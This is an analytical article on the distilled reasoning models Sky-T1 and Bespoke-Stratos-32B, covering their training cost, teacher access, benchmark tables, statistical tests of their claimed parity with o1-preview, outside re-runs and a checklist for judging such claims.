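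A first version, trained on pairs chosen for length alone, became less accurate on hard problems because it stopped checking too soon. The team therefore added 1,000 pairs in which a longer correct answer was preferred to a short wrong one, and 500 pairs from coding problems. The final model's answers were 37% shorter on AIME and 57% shorter on the hard LiveCodeBench problems, with no change in accuracy on either.

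Flash cost $275. Unlike the $450 figure, this includes making the data, with about $190 spent on generating answers and $25 on rewriting them. The single training run took two and a half hours and cost $60, less than a quarter of the total. Griggs and colleagues found the method sensitive to its settings and tried several combinations, but the $275 does not appear to include those trials.

### Access to a teacher

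The recipe needs a teacher model whose full reasoning is visible and whose owner lets others train on it. R1 meets both conditions. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that R1 is not fully open source because DeepSeek did not publish the training data, though distillation does not require that data. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep generating traces even if DeepSeek changes or closes its paid service.

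Permission to train on Sky-T1's data is less clear. QwQ's licence is permissive, but GPT-4o-mini rewrote every trace that NovaSky generated, so Sky-T1 was trained partly on an OpenAI model's text. OpenAI's terms had led Huang and colleagues to restrict their distillation of o1. Bespoke Labs used GPT-4o-mini only to judge answers and trained on R1's output unchanged.

Running the teacher on your own hardware can be harder than training the student. QwQ has 32 billion parameters, which take up about 65 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a single H100. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which need 671 gigabytes even at one byte each. The eight-processor machine that was enough to train Bespoke-Stratos-32B has only 640 gigabytes.

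## Testing the claim of parity with o1-preview

Sky-T1's announced scores match o1-preview's in mathematics and code but are far lower in science, and its AIME score in later tests was well below the announced one. The evidence for parity in mathematics is stronger for Bespoke-Stratos-32B. Its lead in code is less certain, because NovaSky's researchers got a much lower score with the same training data.

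### The announced scores

The table gives percentages of correct answers. NovaSky published the base model's scores. Bespoke Labs published the rest, repeating NovaSky's figures for Sky-T1 and o1-preview. For DeepSeek's distilled model, the first number comes from Bespoke Labs' own test and the second from DeepSeek.

| Benchmark | Base model | Sky-T1 | Bespoke-Stratos-32B | o1-preview | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
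|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 63.3 | 40.0 | 66.7 / 72.6 |
| MATH500 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 93.0 | 81.4 | 89.8 / 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 45.5 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 61.1 / 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 84.6 | 86.3 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 91.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 40.8 | 56.8 | 75.2 | 54.9 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 9.8 | 17.9 | 26.2 | 16.3 | 38.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, overall | 48.9 | 57.9 | 71.1 | 59.1 | 72.2 |

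(The base model's overall LiveCodeBench score is a weighted average of its scores for the three grades.)

The claim of parity clearly fails on GPQA Diamond, where Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos trail o1-preview by 17 or 18 points. The training traces contain little science, and QwQ, Sky-T1's teacher, scored only 52.5%.

Sky-T1 also scores slightly below o1-preview on LiveCodeBench as a whole. The percentages are consistent with a set of 511 problems, which would mean o1-preview solved 302 and Sky-T1 solved 296. Sky-T1 would then have solved 12 fewer easy problems and six more of the others.

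### How much could be chance

A test is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, so a model's score on it will be somewhat higher or lower than its score on all such questions. The typical size of this error is the standard error. For a score p on a test of n questions:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

On AIME's 30 questions, Sky-T1 scored 43.3% (13 correct) and o1-preview scored 40.0% (12 correct), each with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 13 points here. Sky-T1's lead of one question, or 3.3 points, is about a quarter of that. As a rough rule, chance alone produces a gap of more than two standard errors about one time in twenty.

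| Benchmark | Sky-T1 minus o1-preview | In standard errors | Bespoke-Stratos-32B minus o1-preview | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +3.3 | 0.3 | +23.3 | 1.9 |
| MATH500 | +1.0 | 0.4 | +11.6 | 5.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | −1.2 | 0.4 | +12.0 | 4.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | −18.4 | 3.9 | −17.1 | 3.7 |

On AIME, Bespoke's model solved 19 questions and o1-preview solved 12, but that lead is slightly under two standard errors. The model's announced leads on MATH500 and LiveCodeBench are much harder to attribute to chance.

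Showing parity requires evidence that the true difference is small. The AIME scores can't provide it, since they are compatible with Sky-T1 being anywhere from 22 points worse than o1-preview to 28 points better. The range is narrower on MATH500 (4 points worse to 6 better) and LiveCodeBench (7 worse to 5 better), so NovaSky's case depends mostly on those two tests.

These calculations treat the scores as independent, but both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. It is usually more precise to compare the models question by question, counting only the questions that one model solved and the other missed. Suppose Bespoke's model solved all 12 of the AIME questions that o1-preview solved, plus seven more. If the models were equally good, a split as lopsided as seven to nil would occur less than 2% of the time. But the totals would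 be the same if Bespoke's model alone solved 11 questions and o1-preview alone solved four, and equally good models would produce a split as lopsided as that about 12% of the time. The announcements give only totals, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

### Bespoke's comparison with DeepSeek's model

Bespoke Labs also claimed that its model nearly matched R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with 47 times fewer examples, 17,000 against DeepSeek's 800,000. According to the DeepSeek-R1 paper, about 200,000 of DeepSeek's examples were unrelated to reasoning, so the ratio for reasoning examples is closer to 35.

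The two labs also started from different models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-32B without its instruction training. Bespoke Labs started from the Instruct version, so some of DeepSeek's examples may have taught abilities that Bespoke's model already had.

In Bespoke Labs' own tests, its model got one fewer question right than DeepSeek's on AIME, and scored three points lower on GPQA Diamond and three points higher on MATH500. DeepSeek reports higher scores for its own model, and Bespoke's model scores below them on all three benchmarks.

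The overall LiveCodeBench scores are only a point apart, but Bespoke's model did better than DeepSeek's on easy problems and worse on hard ones. It solved ten more of the 182 easy problems. Of the 123 hard ones, it solved about 32, while DeepSeek's model solved 47. Each gap is about two standard errors. "Nearly matches" fairly describes the average, but it is a poor guide for anybody who mainly needs help with hard problems.

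An outside experiment makes the broader claim more believable, at least in mathematics. In *Retro-Search*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 40,000 of R1's mathematics traces. The resulting model averaged 75.6% across seven mathematics tests, compared with 77.7% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

### Different scores in NovaSky's own paper

Li and colleagues give new scores for several of these models. In the table, the announced score comes first and the paper's score second.

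| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.2 → 84.8 | 16.7 → 16.7 | 48.9 → 48.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 85.4 → 90.4 | 50.0 → 33.3 | 59.1 → 59.1 |
| o1-preview | 81.4 → 85.5 | 40.0 → 44.6 | 59.1 → 59.1 |
| Student trained on about 17,000 QwQ traces | 82.4 → 87.8 | 43.3 → 33.3 | 57.9 → 57.9 |
| Student trained on Bespoke's dataset | 93.0 → 90.8 | 63.3 → 56.7 | 71.1 → 57.0 |

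The fourth row may compare two different models, because Li and colleagues' data mixture isn't identical to Sky-T1's. The matching LiveCodeBench scores suggest that the models are at least closely related. The new AIME score for o1-preview is the one OpenAI published, so Li and colleagues may not have rerun that model.

On MATH500, the change in testing raised the base model's score by 8.6 points, more than the 6.2 points NovaSky had announced as Sky-T1's gain from training. The base model's new score is therefore higher than the one NovaSky had announced for Sky-T1.

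On AIME, the student model trained on QwQ's traces is now 11 points behind o1-preview instead of three points ahead. It also trails on the 2023 AMC (70.0% against 87.5%) and slightly on OlympiadBench (56.7% against 59.2%).

The student trained on Bespoke's dataset again did well in mathematics. Its AIME score was two questions lower than the announced one but still 12 points above o1-preview's. But in code it scored 14 points less than Bespoke Labs had announced for its own model, and slightly less than o1-preview. On 511 problems, that drop is nearly five standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Both teams used the same base model and dataset, which leaves the training run, the prompt, the token limit and the script that finds the program in the answer as possible causes. Bespoke's lead over o1-preview in code remains doubtful until somebody runs both students through the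 same test.

### Re-runs by outside researchers

A reasoning model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns, so its score changes from one run to the next. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each of nine models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times. A single model's scores on AIME 2024 varied by as much as 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the token choice is, could also move the average by up to 15 points. Running the same test on different computers changed one model's score by up to 8 points.

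Lu and colleagues tested Sky-T1-32B-Preview over five runs, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. The model averaged 27.3% on AIME 2024, or about 8 correct answers instead of the announced 13. The base model averaged 14.0% and QwQ 36.6%. When they had Sky-T1 always pick the most probable token, which removes most of the randomness, it scored 26.7%.

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested Sky-T1-32B-Flash, the variant that NovaSky trained to give shorter answers, 80 times on each question. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 averaged 31.0% and ranged from 16.7% to 40.0% across runs. NovaSky had reported that the shortening did not reduce accuracy on this exam, but every run scored below the reported 43.3%.

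Both re-runs may underestimate the models. NovaSky trained Sky-T1 with a standing instruction to think at length, and testers who omit it may get less reasoning. Sky-T1's AIME 2024 answers averaged about 4,100 tokens in Lu and colleagues' test, against 6,881 in NovaSky's. On AIME 2025 they averaged only about 1,900. Neither group ran o1-preview under the same conditions. Still, Sky-T1 or a closely related model scored between 27% and 33% in three later tests, while o1-preview's published scores are 40.0% and 44.6%. Sky-T1 probably does not match o1-preview on AIME, though it improved greatly on its base model.

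The 80 runs also show that repeating the exam removes only part of the error. Their scores had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 5.0 points. For a score of 31% on 30 questions, the earlier formula gives a standard error of 8.4 points, because it also includes the luck of which questions the exam contains. That luck accounts for √(8.4² − 5.0²), or about 6.8 points, and more runs won't reduce it. Hochlehnert and colleagues list Bespoke-Stratos-32B's AIME result as an average of five attempts. If that is correct, and the model varies about as much as Flash, the standard error of its 63.3% falls only from about 9 points to 8.

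None of these studies re-ran Bespoke-Stratos-32B, but they did test the 7-billion-parameter version, for which Bespoke Labs had announced 20.0% on AIME 2024. Guha and colleagues got only 14.3%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 20.3% over ten runs and Hariri and colleagues 19.7% over 80. The small model's announced score therefore looks sound, which is weak evidence that the larger model's is too.

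### Overlap between training and test questions

Li and colleagues kept AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 out of the training questions, which rules out the most obvious way for the model to have memorised them. However, NovaSky also tracked the AIME 2024 score while choosing its data mixture. Choosing among several versions by their score on one exam tends to inflate that score, even if none of the exam's questions are in the training data.

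AIME 2025 avoids both problems, because students sat it in February 2025, after the release of both models. Lu and colleagues measured 24.7% for Sky-T1 on it and 15.3% for the base model. The 9-point gain is smaller than the 13 points on the 2024 exam, but it shows that the training also helped on new questions. Flash dropped from 31.0% on the 2024 exam to 22.0% on the 2025 exam. The average of all 20 model configurations that Hariri and colleagues tested fell almost as much, from 62.0% to 53.3%, so the newer exam was probably just harder for these models.

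It is less clear whether the training data overlapped with MATH500. Its questions come from MATH, and both teams trained on a part of NuminaMath that also comes from MATH. Li and colleagues do not mention MATH500 when they describe what they excluded. One of their experiments is weak evidence against a large overlap, because training on NuminaMath's short solutions lowered the base model's MATH500 score, whereas memorised test answers should have raised it.

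### Effects outside mathematics and code

Training on a narrow set of subjects can damage a model's other abilities. Li and colleagues checked for this with MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge), ARC-C (school science questions), MGSM (grade-school mathematics problems in several languages) and a test of following instructions.

| Test | Base model | Trained on 17,000 R1 traces | Trained on 17,000 QwQ traces | QwQ-32B-Preview |
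|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.1 | 73.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| ARC-C | 49.4 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| Instruction following | 78.7 | 77.8 | 75.8 | 42.5 |
| MGSM | 42.3 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 19.1 |

The students kept most of the base model's general knowledge and ability to follow instructions. QwQ was much worse at following instructions. On MGSM, however, the students scored about a fifth lower than the base model, possibly because they were trained on traces written mostly in English.

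However, the base model's MGSM score is suspiciously low. MGSM consists of translated questions from GSM8K, an English collection on which Lu and colleagues measured 95.4% for the same model. The scoring script may have failed to recognise some correct answers, so the drop does not reliably measure the damage. It is still a reason to test the students in other languages before using them there.

### Comparison with newer small models

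Much smaller open models overtook both students within months. Hariri and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model from mid-2025, the same way they tested Flash. It averaged 77.2% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025. Its worst run on the 2024 exam, at 66.7%, beat Flash's best run and Bespoke-Stratos-32B's announced score. EXAONE-4.0-1.2B, which has about one twenty-seventh as many parameters as Sky-T1, averaged 57.0% on the 2024 exam. Large companies trained both of these smaller models, so the comparisons concern ability and not cost.

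### How to judge a claim of parity

1. Turn each percentage into a number of questions and calculate the standard error of the difference. To support parity, the whole plausible range of differences has to be small.
2. Find out who ran each model and with what settings. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, treat the prompt, sampling settings, token limit and stopping rule as part of the system that a score describes.
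3. Compare the base model's score with scores that other testers have published for it. If it is unusually low, the test may exaggerate the gain from training.
4. For a test as small as AIME, look for an average of at least ten runs, which is the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend. If answers to individual questions are available, compare the models question by question.
5. Look for results on questions that the developers could not have used. Guha and colleagues removed training examples that resembled their test questions, and set several tests aside until they had finished choosing their data.
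6. Check at least one subject that the training data barely covers. For these two models, GPQA Diamond alone was enough to limit the claim to mathematics and code.
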